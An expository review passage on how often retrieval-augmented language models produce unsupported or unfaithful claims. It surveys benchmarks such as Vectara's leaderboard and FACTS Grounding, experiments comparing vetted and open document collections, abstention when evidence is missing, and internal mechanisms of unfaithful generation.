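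By 2025 the leading models had similar scores. Late that year Vectara replaced its 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, some of them 32,000 tokens long (roughly 24,000 words), from fields including law, medicine, finance and technology. About half are complex, such as a reference manual on how an electronic device chooses its startup mode. Hallucination rates are much higher on the new set, so comparing them with the old results would wrongly suggest that models had suddenly got worse.

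At the launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Google's newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. All of these companies have since released newer models, whose rates may differ.

Verifier errors could make these rates too low or too high. HHEM missed many of the unfaithful answers in Yu and colleagues' relabelled sets, which suggests that the true rates are higher, but false alarms could make even a rate as low as 3.3% too high. Outsiders can't read the flagged summaries because the collection is private, which also prevents developers from training on it. A difference of a point or two between models therefore means little. The difference between 3% and 13% is harder to attribute to noise, though HHEM might still wrongly flag one model's style more often than another's.

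### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark requires longer and more varied answers. It launched with 1,719 examples (Google DeepMind, 2024). Each contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that can be answered from the document, and an instruction to use only that document. One request is for a federal appeals court's conclusion about medical marijuana prosecutions, and another is for a summary of a hospital's findings on pregnancy after 40.

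*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which keeps the same examples but changes the judges. Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each read the whole answer and fail it if any informative claim lacks support in the prompt. They also disqualify evasive answers. If the user asks why revenue fell in the third quarter, an answer that the company "faced challenges" is faithful but too vague to be useful, so it fails. The score is the share of answers that pass, averaged over the two judges.

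In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 69.9%, GPT-5 with 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro with 69.0%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1%. GPT-5.2 had taken the lead with 76.17% by March 2026, according to Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on AI evaluation.

The judges' own error rates make it unlikely that the best model of early 2026 really made something up in a quarter of its answers. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges' ratings with human ratings of 320 answers, and their published percentages imply the following counts.

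| | Passed, of 252 answers that people rated grounded | Passed, of 68 answers that people rated ungrounded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210 | 35 |
| GPT-5 | 183 | 22 |

Gemini passed about half of the ungrounded answers, and GPT-5 failed more than a quarter of the grounded ones. On average, the judges passed 78% of the answers that people rated grounded and 42% of those that people rated ungrounded. If the same error rates held on the leaderboard, a model that never wrote an unsupported claim would score only about 78%. GPT-5.2's score is close to that. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which corrects a reported share for a test's errors, gives

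s = (0.762 − 0.419) / (0.780 − 0.419) ≈ 0.95,

so about 95% of GPT-5.2's answers would have been fully grounded by human standards.

This estimate is rough, because chance variation in a sample of 320 could move it by ten points or more and the human raters may have been lenient. The error rates also cannot be the same for every model. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%, below the 42% that these rates would give a model whose answers were all ungrounded, so either the judges' error rates were different for o3 or they disqualified many of its answers as evasive. The scores may also be biased, since language models tend to rate their own output more highly. Cheng and colleagues used judges from two companies to reduce this bias. Models from the two judges' families still have the four highest scores in the table, but they also have the two lowest.

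A second source of confusion is that the benchmark scores whole answers, while most studies of deployed tools count claims. If each claim in an answer has the same chance f of being supported, and errors occur independently, an answer with n claims is fully supported with probability

P(no unsupported claim) = f<sup>n</sup>.

If each answer contains 20 claims, an arbitrary but plausible number, a 76% pass rate would mean that 1.4% of claims are unsupported, and a 95% pass rate would mean 0.3%. Both figures are far below the 11.0% that Xu and colleagues found in Google's AI Overviews. The models and verifiers differ, but a gap that large suggests that many of the unsupported claims in deployed search tools result from conditions that these tests remove, such as a poor match between the question and the retrieved pages.

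The low rate of unsupported claims is encouraging for operators of vetted collections, provided their systems retrieve the right document, but less so for anyone who relies on whole answers. Even if 99.7% of claims are supported, an operator serving 10,000 answers of this length a day would send out roughly 500 with at least one unsupported claim.

### What makes the task harder

The raters who wrote the FACTS requests were told to avoid any that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or logical reasoning, but professional users of vetted collections make requests that need these.

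Models also hallucinated consistently more on complex articles than on simple ones in Vectara's new set. Vetted collections tend to consist of court opinions, clinical guidelines and technical manuals, which are closer to the complex articles. Choosing documents for their authority could therefore make the model's output less faithful to them, even though the documents themselves are more accurate. Some of the difference may come from HHEM, however, because a verifier can also make mistakes on technical text.

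Vectara found a similar trend for length, with higher rates for longer articles. This may be because models lose track of details in long inputs, or because longer articles allow longer summaries, which contain more claims that could be wrong. The limit on a summary is a fifth of the article's length. If 1% of claims are unsupported, a summary with five claims has a 4.9% chance of containing an error and one with twenty has an 18.2% chance. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili's experiments with Balzac's novels avoid this problem because the questions were about particular facts hidden in the text. Models still answered some of them unfaithfully when the text was very long, so length itself probably does some harm.

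A RAG system usually gives the model several documents at once. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) asked five models to summarise what whole sets of news articles and conversations contained on one topic. People had already marked the main points on each topic in these sets. On average, up to 75% of a summary's content was hallucinated, and the errors tended to come towards the end.

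That figure is far higher than any in the single-document rankings, but it measures a share of content rather than of summaries, and it comes from the worst results. The task also required models to leave out everything off the topic, which plain summarisation does not, and the models are now two years old. The position of the errors is more informative because it is consistent with models reporting the clear points first and then continuing to write after they run out of them.

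Something similar can happen when the document does not contain the answer. Both rankings mostly leave this case untested, because every FACTS request has an answer in its document and models in Vectara's ranking can decline an article without affecting their hallucination rate. A small vetted collection will often lack the answer. In Zhang, Peng and colleagues' paired tests, most models answered too readily when the evidence was missing. A model could therefore do well on FACTS and still invent answers when a search of a vetted collection finds nothing useful.

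A summary can also misrepresent a scientific paper more subtly, by overgeneralising its findings. A trial might report that a drug lowered blood pressure in the adults who took it, and a summary might state that the drug lowers blood pressure. The summary has invented nothing, but by using the present tense and leaving out who took the drug, it implies that the result holds for everyone, at any dose. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models generalised more broadly than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases.

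People who write about science generalise too, so Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with summaries by human experts. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, so better leaderboard scores may not mean fewer errors of this kind. This matters particularly for medical collections, because even if every paper is sound and correctly cited, a doctor reading a summary could believe that a result applies to a patient whom the trial would have excluded.

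### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. This might help by giving the model room to check its answer against the source, but it also gives the model more opportunity to draw conclusions that the source does not contain.

Vectara's results suggest that reasoning models are less faithful. In late 2025, the reasoning models it singled out all had hallucination rates above 10%, while the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led the ranking. Vectara had earlier reported that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, hallucinated more than DeepSeek-V3. That is a closer comparison because DeepSeek built both on the same base model. One possible reason is that training a model to reason rewards it for making inferences, which the leaderboard's prompt forbids.

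The results on FACTS Grounding are different. GPT-5, which writes out a chain of thought, scored 69.6%, while GPT-4.1, which does not, scored 45.6%. But o3 and o4-mini, which also write one out, scored only 36.2% and 29.3%. Gemini 3 Pro came within about five points of the leader on FACTS but did not make the top 25 on Vectara's list. A reasoning step alone does not seem to determine how faithful a model is, and what the developer rewarded in training may matter more.

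In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave small reasoning models questions with a passage that contained the answer, and had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, check each sentence of the reasoning against the passage. They also identified the key steps, the ones that mattered most for the answer. These are the results for two models on questions about news articles.

| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
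|---|---|---|
| Answers faithful to the passage | 67.4% | 92.0% |
| Chains with every sentence faithful | 6.0% | 28.4% |
| Chains with every key step faithful | 39.1% | 52.9% |

One unfaithful sentence fails the entire chain, so most sentences could have been faithful even though only 6% of chains passed. If each sentence in a 30-sentence chain is independently faithful with probability f, then f<sup>30</sup> = 0.06 gives an f of about 91%. Some of the unfaithful sentences are also only asides. But most of the smaller model's chains had at least one key step that the passage did not fully support, and many of those chains still led to a faithful answer.

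Nie and colleagues then tested whether unfaithful steps are harmless when the answer is right. For each case with a correct answer and an unfaithful step, they had GPT-5.2 write five new questions about the subject of that step, and kept the one that produced the most errors. The two models gave unfaithful answers to 59% and 49% of the questions kept. This selection makes the figures deliberately pessimistic, but they still show that a model can misread the source and answer correctly, and that further questions can reveal the misreading.

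The researchers also retrained the models. During training, HHEM checked each step, and the model earned a reward for faithful steps and a penalty for unfaithful ones. When HHEM found an unfaithful step, the model started again from the last faithful one. Across five sets of questions, the share of the DeepSeek model's answers that were faithful rose from 66.2% to 79.8%, and its accuracy score rose from 44.9 to 62.3. Training alone raised this small model's faithfulness by more than 13 points. Better documents could not have produced that gain, because the passages were unchanged and already contained the answers.

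These models could run on a phone, and their results do not apply to the leading ones. In Nie and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek answered 87.2% of the same news questions faithfully. But an operator who chooses a small model to save money may lose more faithfulness than a better collection can restore.

### Whether the additions do any harm

Some of the content that these tests count as errors is true. Maynez and colleagues argued that a good summary may draw on background knowledge as long as it stays factual. A sports reporter who explains why a result matters helps the reader, even if the explanation isn't in the match report. On this view, penalising every addition exaggerates the problem.

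The objection is correct that a hallucination rate overstates how much of the text is false. The size of the overstatement depends on what share of the additions are true, which in 2020 was less than one in ten. That share is probably higher now because current models contain much more factual knowledge, but none of the large rankings measures it.

However, the defence does not excuse contradictions, such as calling Sadiq Khan a former mayor when the article presents him as a candidate. It also does little to excuse overgeneralised findings, because nobody has tested the added scope. And in both rankings the model is told not to use outside knowledge, so an addition shows that it failed to follow the instruction on which a restricted system depends. FACTS already makes some allowance for additions, since its judges accept statements that need no support.

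Background knowledge is also most reliable on subjects that many people have written about. A model that adds the year of a London election will usually get it right, but when it fills a gap in a hospital's internal protocol or a company's contract, it can draw only on how such documents usually read. Many vetted collections consist of such documents, so truth rates measured on news articles would probably be too high for systems that use those collections.

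How much an unsupported claim matters also depends on who reads it and why. These tests don't capture that, because nobody needed Vectara's summaries and hired raters wrote the FACTS requests for testing.

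## Experiments that change the document collection

Researchers can test vetting more directly by keeping the model and the questions the same and changing only the documents. The model answers once from a vetted collection, once from the open web or a larger body of literature, and once with no documents. Differences between the answers should come from the documents or from how well the search works on each collection.

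Collections differ in coverage as well as reliability. A system with a vetted collection might make fewer errors because its sources are better, or because it finds fewer answers and declines more questions.

### Cancer questions in Japan

Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, built six chatbots, three with GPT-3.5 and three with GPT-4. For each model, one chatbot could search only the Cancer Information Service (CIS), a website run by Japan's National Cancer Center and written and reviewed by its medical staff. Another used the top ten Google results, and the third had no documents. The researchers prompted the chatbots to admit when they did not know an answer and not to make one up.

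The team prepared 62 questions in Japanese of the kind that patients and families ask. They took 31 from material on the CIS website. The other 31 came from posts on a public question-and-answer forum, and the team confirmed that the CIS website did not cover them. Each chatbot answered each question once, which gave 372 responses.

One author, with eight years' experience at a university hospital, classified the responses and consulted a physician with more than 20 years in cancer information about unclear cases. The abstract describes two independent reviewers, but the limitations section refers to one. A response counted as a hallucination if it contained invented names or incorrect information, or made an unproven claim that could cause medical harm.

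| Chatbot | Answered, of 31 questions CIS covers | Hallucinations | Answered, of 31 questions CIS lacks | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIS, GPT-4 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CIS, GPT-3.5 | 30 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Google, GPT-4 | 14 | 2 | 16 | 6 |
| Google, GPT-3.5 | 28 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| No documents, GPT-4 | 31 | 12 | 31 | 11 |
| No documents, GPT-3.5 | 31 | 15 | 31 | 10 |

The paper's rates are percentages of all questions, including those a chatbot declined to answer. The two CIS chatbots together hallucinated on 2% of questions, the Google chatbots on 18% and the chatbots without documents on 39%. As percentages of only the questions they answered, the rates are 4%, 28% and 39%. After adjusting for the model, the odds of a hallucination were 9.4 times as high with Google as with CIS, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 17.5.

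Most of the difference between CIS and Google comes from questions that the CIS chatbots declined. The Google chatbots produced 20 more hallucinations than the CIS chatbots, 17 of them on questions that the CIS website did not cover. On the questions it did cover, the CIS chatbots hallucinated twice in 52 answers and the Google chatbots five times in 42, a difference that could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.24). The experiment is good evidence that a vetted collection prevents harmful answers if the model declines questions the collection does not cover, but much weaker evidence that vetted text improves the answers a model does give.

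Declining to answer made the chatbots less useful in some cases. For questions outside the CIS website, the Google chatbots gave 21 answers without a hallucination, though some were vague. The CIS chatbots gave no such answers. GPT-4 also declined 9 of the 31 questions that the website covered. Nishisako and colleagues suggest that the search failed to find the right page or that the database stored the text badly.

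The design also favoured CIS somewhat, because the team wrote half of the questions from CIS pages. A real service would receive a different mix of covered and uncovered questions, so its overall rates would differ.

The scores measure truth and harm, so they do not show whether the answers were faithful to their sources. When asked which mushroom works best against cancer, both Google chatbots named turkey tail, and the reviewers counted this as a hallucination. The claim may have come from a web page, in which case the chatbots reported a bad source faithfully. But GPT-4 also named turkey tail without any documents, so the claim could have come from memory. Nishisako and colleagues did not check the pages that Google returned, so either explanation is possible.

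### Swapping medical collections

A larger comparison suggests that coverage can matter more than careful editing. In *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on 7,663 multiple-choice questions. Three of the five question sets came from medical exams, and two covered biomedical research findings. For each question, the model received 32 passages from one collection.

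The collections included 18 medical textbooks, the clinical reference StatPearls, Wikipedia and 23.9 million abstracts from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. These are the percentages of correct answers with one search method, averaged over the question sets.

| Collection | Examination questions | Research questions | All five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4 | 55.1 | 60.7 |
| StatPearls | 64.3 | 45.2 | 56.6 |
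| Textbooks | 65.8 | 45.5 | 57.7 |
| Wikipedia | 64.2 | 51.5 | 59.1 |
| PubMed | 64.3 | 77.9 | 69.7 |
| All four combined | 66.7 | 78.8 | 71.6 |

On research questions, GPT-3.5 scored about ten points lower with textbooks or StatPearls than with no documents. The evidence for these questions was in PubMed, and textbooks rarely contain the results of individual studies. The model apparently used the retrieved passages even though it would have done better from memory. Retrieving from PubMed, whose articles nobody selects individually for this purpose, raised the score by 23 points.

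These figures probably exaggerate the practical harm of a narrow collection, because the format forced the model to choose an option even when it had no evidence. They also provide little evidence about faithfulness, because Xiong and colleagues scored only the chosen option, not the model's written reasons. A correct choice could have come with an explanation that the passages contradicted.

More recently, *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) reported that retrieval from a textbook collection significantly improved the answers of newer open models. This need not conflict with the earlier result, since textbooks also slightly raised GPT-3.5's examination scores.

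*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) tested a current model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 3,200 clinical scenarios with a closed collection of guideline documents. With one retrieved document per scenario, 87.0% of its output followed the guidelines, compared with a baseline of 83.1%. Retrieving more than three documents brought little further improvement.

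When the search could return only one document, it found the one each scenario was based on about 58% of the time. Even if the model scored 100% in those cases, it must have averaged about 69% in the others, where it relied on memory or related documents, to reach 87.0% overall. Its advice may well have been sound, but an operator who assumed that the retrieved guideline supported each recommendation would often have been wrong.

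### When the collection lacks the answer

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined in *Sufficient Context* what models do when the retrieved text cannot answer the question. They call a text sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definitive, plausible answer. In a later article, *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, two of the same researchers, Rashtchian and Juan (2025), give the example of a question that asks which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. A passage that places the room at CERN is sufficient, but one about mistyped addresses and deleted pages is not, even though it is entirely about 404 errors.

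A sufficient text can still be false, because the definition requires only that it supply an answer. Sufficiency therefore describes coverage, not the reliability that vetting is meant to ensure.

For one test, people judged the retrieved text sufficient for 63 of 115 difficult questions and insufficient for the other 52. Joren and colleagues then classified each model's answers as correct, wrong or declined.

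| Model | Wrong, sufficient text | Wrong, insufficient text | Declined, insufficient text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

All five models declined at least half of the questions that they lacked the evidence for, but they still answered 15% to 40% of them wrongly. These models date from 2024, so the rates are out of date. The pattern still matters for a vetted collection, because narrowing the collection leaves more questions without sufficient evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong answers rose from about one in thirty when the evidence was sufficient to more than one in three when it wasn't.

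Adding documents also made models less likely to decline to answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when it had no documents but only 18.6% when it had some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Much of this drop is an intended effect of retrieval, since the documents answered many of the questions. But irrelevant documents may also encourage a model to answer.

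Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without documents and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient documents. The second figure covers only questions for which the search had failed. Those questions are probably harder than average, so some of the increase would have appeared even if the documents had no effect.

Joren and colleagues tried to teach a small model, Mistral 7B, to abstain. They trained it on 2,000 questions, replacing the answers to 400 that had insufficient text with "I don't know". After training, the model declined 2.2% of questions that required several steps, down from 11.8%. The other 1,600 examples seem to have taught it to answer even when the text was insufficient, because a version trained only on real answers never declined.

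A remedy requiring much less effort worked better in a small study from November 2026, *When the Knowledge Runs Out*. Mohammadi (2026) wrote three-part questions and gave the model reference material that covered one, two or all three parts. One question was whether a visa applicant must pay Britain's health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free and whether the family is covered. In one version, the material left out the second part, which can lead a model to infer that paying the surcharge makes all care free.

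With a prompt that only introduced the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the missing parts, and the older Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. Mohammadi then added one sentence to the prompt, telling the model to answer only from the material and to say when it did not cover something. The rates fell to 0% for Claude and 6% for Llama, but Llama also withheld 7% of the answers that the material did contain, up from 1%.

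Unlike most of these experiments, Mohammadi's measures faithfulness. Even with the instruction, the models sometimes overstated the material. For example, "most programmes require 6.5" in an English test became "the required score is 6.5". Claude Haiku 4.5, used as judge, found added claims of this sort in 2% and 8% of the parts that the material covered. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 17% and 19%.

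Vetting would not remove these errors, just as it would not correct overgeneralised summaries of sound scientific papers. The study is small, and one person wrote its 30 cases, but the instruction's effect is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

*LIT-RAGBench* (2026) reports that many models gave plausible but unsupported answers when evidence was insufficient, while others, especially small ones, declined questions that they had enough information to answer. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, a large open model, did so 12% of the time.

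*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested an instruction to abstain on small models, using passages in which the researcher had replaced the correct answer with a plausible wrong one. According to Mohammadi's summary of the results, the instruction worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. Vetting and the instruction are therefore complementary, because vetting keeps out some of the misleading passages that the instruction does not catch, and the instruction deals with the gaps in evidence that vetting creates.

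### The trade-off in numbers

Suppose a service receives 1,000 questions. The open web contains answers to 950 of them, and the model gets 12% of those wrong, either because the page is wrong or because the model misreports it. A vetted collection contains answers to 700, and the model gets 4% of those wrong. When the documents lack an answer, one version of the model guesses 70% of the time, and 60% of its guesses are wrong. Another version always declines. The 70% figure is close to the rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 without the extra instruction.

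| | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open web, model guesses | 850 | 135 | 15 |
| Vetted collection, model guesses | 756 | 154 | 90 |
| Open web, model declines | 836 | 114 | 50 |
| Vetted collection, model declines | 672 | 28 | 300 |

Vetting cuts errors on the answerable questions from 114 to 28, whether the model guesses or declines on the rest. If it guesses, it also gives 126 wrong answers to questions the vetted collection cannot answer, compared with 21 for the web, so the vetted service gives more wrong answers overall. If it declines, vetting removes three quarters of the wrong answers but leaves 300 people without an answer. The CIS chatbots behaved this way, declining every question that the website did not cover.

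In general, let c be the share of questions that the collection can answer, e the error rate on those, g the chance that the model guesses when the answer is missing, and w the chance that a guess is wrong. Then

share wrong = c × e + (1 − c) × g × w.

The two services give wrong answers at the same rate when 0.114 + 0.03g = 0.028 + 0.18g, so g is about 0.57. With these numbers, vetting reduces wrong answers only if the model guesses on fewer than about 57% of the questions that cannot be answered from its documents.

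The effect on faithfulness is larger. When the model guesses, 210 of the vetted service's 910 answers (23%) have no basis in its documents, compared with 35 of 985 (4%) for the web. A test of correctness would count 84 of the vetted service's guesses as correct, through luck or the model's memory, although its documents support none of them.

Real benchmarks have the same problem. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested two models that other researchers had trained to answer only from retrieved documents. After the training, one model's accuracy fell from 49.1% to 22.7% and the other's from 57.9% to 24.5%. Much of the fall came from declining questions that other models answered correctly. The benchmark accepts correct answers from memory, so it penalises a model for doing what the operator of a vetted collection would want.

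A system can reduce the drawbacks of narrowing the collection by searching again. Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*, describe a Google product that checks whether the retrieved text is sufficient and, if it isn't, searches for whatever is missing. It correctly answered 90.1% of 824 multi-step questions when Google added three unrelated collections to the one containing the answers, nearly as many as with that collection alone.

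An operator might therefore combine several vetted collections without losing much accuracy. But the added collections were irrelevant rather than unreliable, so the test does not show how the product would handle unreliable sources.

### Comparing faithfulness itself

None of the comparisons between collections so far measured whether a vetted collection makes answers more faithful. To measure that, a researcher would have to check each answer against both the text the model received and the truth.

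DiGiacomo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demo*, came closest to testing whether restricting sources prevents unfaithful synthesis. They had GPT-4o answer a specialist physician's 20 questions about long COVID using different collections, including one expert guideline, the guideline plus three systematic reviews, the papers that the guideline cites, and PubMed. GPT-4o then compared the answers in pairs and chose the one better supported by the text retrieved for it.

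The collection containing the guideline and reviews ranked highest for faithfulness. The guideline alone beat its own references with a win rate of 57.5%. Ties count as half a win, so this is three more wins than losses in 20 comparisons, which could easily be chance. The search method also differed between the small collections and PubMed.

Still, a plausible explanation for the result is that a model can repeat the conclusions stated in guidelines and reviews, but has to draw its own from a set of individual studies. If so, choosing documents that already summarise the evidence could make answers more faithful as well as more accurate.

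The physician's comments on one question show why an answer's truth has to be checked separately from its faithfulness to sources. The answer from PubMed recommended exercise training, based on a review that had adopted the treatment from other diseases. Specialists warn that standard exercise programmes can make long COVID worse. The model may have reported the review accurately, in which case a faithfulness score would not have flagged the most dangerous sentence in the answer.

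Bal and Puhan compared five methods of selecting passages for GPT-4o-mini from a fixed collection of 40,181 passages drawn from PubMed. Precision, which measures how relevant the selected passages were, ranged from 0.671 to 0.852, but faithfulness only ranged from 0.893 to 0.902. This suggests that selecting more relevant passages does not by itself make a model more faithful.

Bal and Puhan's metric checked for contradictions and could miss unsupported additions. They attribute the steady scores to their prompt, which told the model to use only the documents. Since they used the same prompt in every run, the experiment cannot confirm this.

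### Taking a legal system apart

In *Where Does Legal AI Fail?*, Kim and Lee (2025), of the Korean university KAIST, tried to trace wrong answers to the stage that caused them. They used 1,039 questions that citizens had sent to South Korea's Ministry of Economy and Finance, with the officials' replies as reference answers. The collection consisted of the statutes and decrees themselves, the most authoritative sources for such questions. They combined three search methods, two rerankers (models that reorder the search results by relevance) and two language models to make 12 versions of the system.

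The official texts improved accuracy only slightly. GPT-4o answered 10.4% of questions correctly without documents and between 12.5% and 13.8% with them. For EXAONE-3.5, a model built for Korean, the share rose from 9.5% to between 11.3% and 14.4%.

Wrong answers fell more sharply, from 58.6% to at most 28.0% for EXAONE and from 48.5% to at most 43.4% for GPT-4o. However, most of EXAONE's drop in wrong answers was offset by a rise in "inconclusive" ones, meaning that GPT-4o, which judged each answer twice with the order of the two texts reversed, gave conflicting verdicts.

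For 52% to 56% of the questions, the top 200 search results included none of the laws that the officials had cited, probably because citizens describe their problems in everyday words and statutes use technical ones. Yet when GPT-4o classified the causes of its own wrong answers, it attributed about 72% of them to misinterpreting the law and about 27% to retrieval. If that division is right, most of the errors would remain even with a perfect search.

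There is good reason to doubt this, because the judge saw the question, the model's answer and the official's reply, but not the articles that the search had retrieved. It could recognise that an answer named a relevant law and reached the wrong conclusion, but not whether the model had misread the article or, because retrieval had failed, had never received it and was working from memory.

The paper's statistical analysis also suggests that retrieval mattered more than the judge's figures indicate. In all six versions that used GPT-4o, questions had significantly fewer wrong answers when the relevant laws ranked higher.

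Kim and Lee also report that finding more of the relevant laws could make answers worse, and suggest that too much text overwhelms the model. The evidence for this is thin, because the relationship with correct answers was statistically significant in only 2 of the 12 versions, and the language model received 20 articles in every version, regardless of how many relevant laws were among the 200 search results. A judge that read those 20 articles could have distinguished answers that misreported the law from answers the model wrote without having received it.

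## Experiments on how models use the documents they are given

Researchers can distinguish misreading a document from failing to retrieve it by supplying the document themselves and then changing something else, such as a fact in the text, a component inside the model or the rule for picking the next word. If unsupported claims become rarer while the document collection stays the same, at least part of the problem was in the generation stage.

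That does not rule out the collection as a cause, because a clearer document might have prevented the same misreading that a better writing method prevents.

### When memory and document disagree

A document may contradict the answer a model learned in training. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, created such conflicts with 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. They first asked each question without a document to find the model's answer from memory. Then they supplied a document that contained the answer, sometimes altered.

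One question was about the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, which is 30 mg in the reference text. GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It switched to 30 mg when given the original document, and to 45 mg when the researchers had changed the figure in the document to 45 mg. When they changed the figure to 3, 12 or 300 mg, GPT-4o still answered 20 mg.

The table covers the cases in which either the document or the model's memory was right, but not both.

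| Model | Document right: kept wrong memory | Document right: gave neither answer | Document wrong: followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.2% | 5.7% | 31.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 5.1% | 6.8% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.4% | 6.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 5.6% | 60.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.7% | 10.2% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3 | 4.1% | 16.6% | 52.9% |

The first two columns matter most for a vetted collection, where the document is usually right. When the document was right and the model's memory was wrong, models gave the wrong answer from memory 4% to 7% of the time. If we arbitrarily assume that a model's memory is wrong on 30% of questions, this would make only 1% to 2% of all its answers wrong. Five of the six models gave an answer that matched neither their memory nor the document more often than they repeated the wrong memory, so memory is not the only reason that models depart from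 good documents.

The last column shows that a model can be more factual by being less faithful to its documents. Claude Opus had the highest accuracy because it often rejected altered documents, but each rejection was also a failure to report the source. This test gave little sign that such a model would also override vetted documents, since Claude Opus followed correct documents 90.1% of the time and GPT-4o 90.3%.

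Wu and colleagues found that models were more likely to follow a document when they had assigned a low probability to their own answer, and when the document's answer was close to theirs. This is a sensible way to filter out bad pages, but it could also lead a model to reject a sound document with a surprising result, such as a new guideline that cuts a drug's dose to a tenth of the usual amount.

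These models date from 2024, but the paired tests by Zhang, Peng and colleagues cover newer open models. They use both original passages and counterfactual ones, in which a false claim replaces a fact. Under the strict measure, a model passes a pair if it answers correctly when it has the evidence and declines when it doesn't. Gemma 4 31B passed 70.7% of the original pairs but only 34.8% of the counterfactual ones. It chose correctly between answering and declining at similar rates on both (75.7% and 69.7%), so most of the drop came from wrong answers. All 39 models did worse on the counterfactual passages.

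When a model does not follow an altered passage, it is most likely answering from memory, although the alteration can also make the passage incoherent and so harder to read. Tests with false facts exaggerate how often conflicts arise, because most vetted documents agree with what a model has learned. The risk of answering from memory is greatest when a document is newer than the model's training data, such as a revised guideline or a ruling that overturns an old one.

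### Inside the model

Some researchers look for the cause of unfaithful synthesis in the model's internal calculations. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its hidden state, which is updated by a stack of layers in turn. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, including those of the document, and a feed-forward network then adjusts the hidden state further. Earlier research suggests that the feed-forward networks store much of what the model learned in training.

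In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) used this division of labour to estimate whether an answer drew on the document or on the model's memory. They examined Llama 2 7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, on RAGTruth answers and calculated two scores.

The first score measures use of the document. For each token in the answer and each attention head, the researchers took the 10% of document tokens that received the most attention. They averaged the final hidden states of those tokens into a single list e and compared it with the hidden state x of the answer token:

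external context score = (e · x) / (‖e‖ ‖x‖).

The score is high if the head attended to part of the document and the model wrote something close to it in meaning.

The second score measures what a feed-forward network adds. The researchers converted the hidden state into next-word probabilities just before the network (P) and just after it (Q). They then calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. With M as the average of P and Q,

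JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M).

Suppose a model is about to write the year the Marl Bridge opened. Before the network is applied, the model assigns a probability of 90% to 1932, the year in the report, and 10% to 1931. Afterwards it assigns 50% to each. The divergence between the two distributions is 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 0.69.

Of the 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had higher external context scores in faithful answers than in unfaithful ones. Feed-forward networks in the later layers changed the probabilities more in unfaithful answers. Further analysis suggested that the heads usually found the relevant text, but that the model later lost the information while generating the answer.

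To test for causation, Sun and colleagues disrupted the heads that copy text and amplified the suspect networks. Both changes made faithful answers less probable, and by more than the same changes to other components did, so faithful writing depends on these components. But disrupting a copying mechanism would harm faithful text whatever normally causes errors. The researchers got better evidence by doing the opposite. When they strengthened the copying heads and weakened the networks at suspicious tokens, GPT-4o tended to judge the new answers more truthful, although the documents were the same.

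The explanation is still incomplete. The divergence is symmetric, so a network that moved the probabilities towards the document's year would get the same score as one that moved them away from it. On RAGTruth, the two scores together ranked an unfaithful answer as more suspicious than a faithful one only 73% to 82% of the time, depending on the model.

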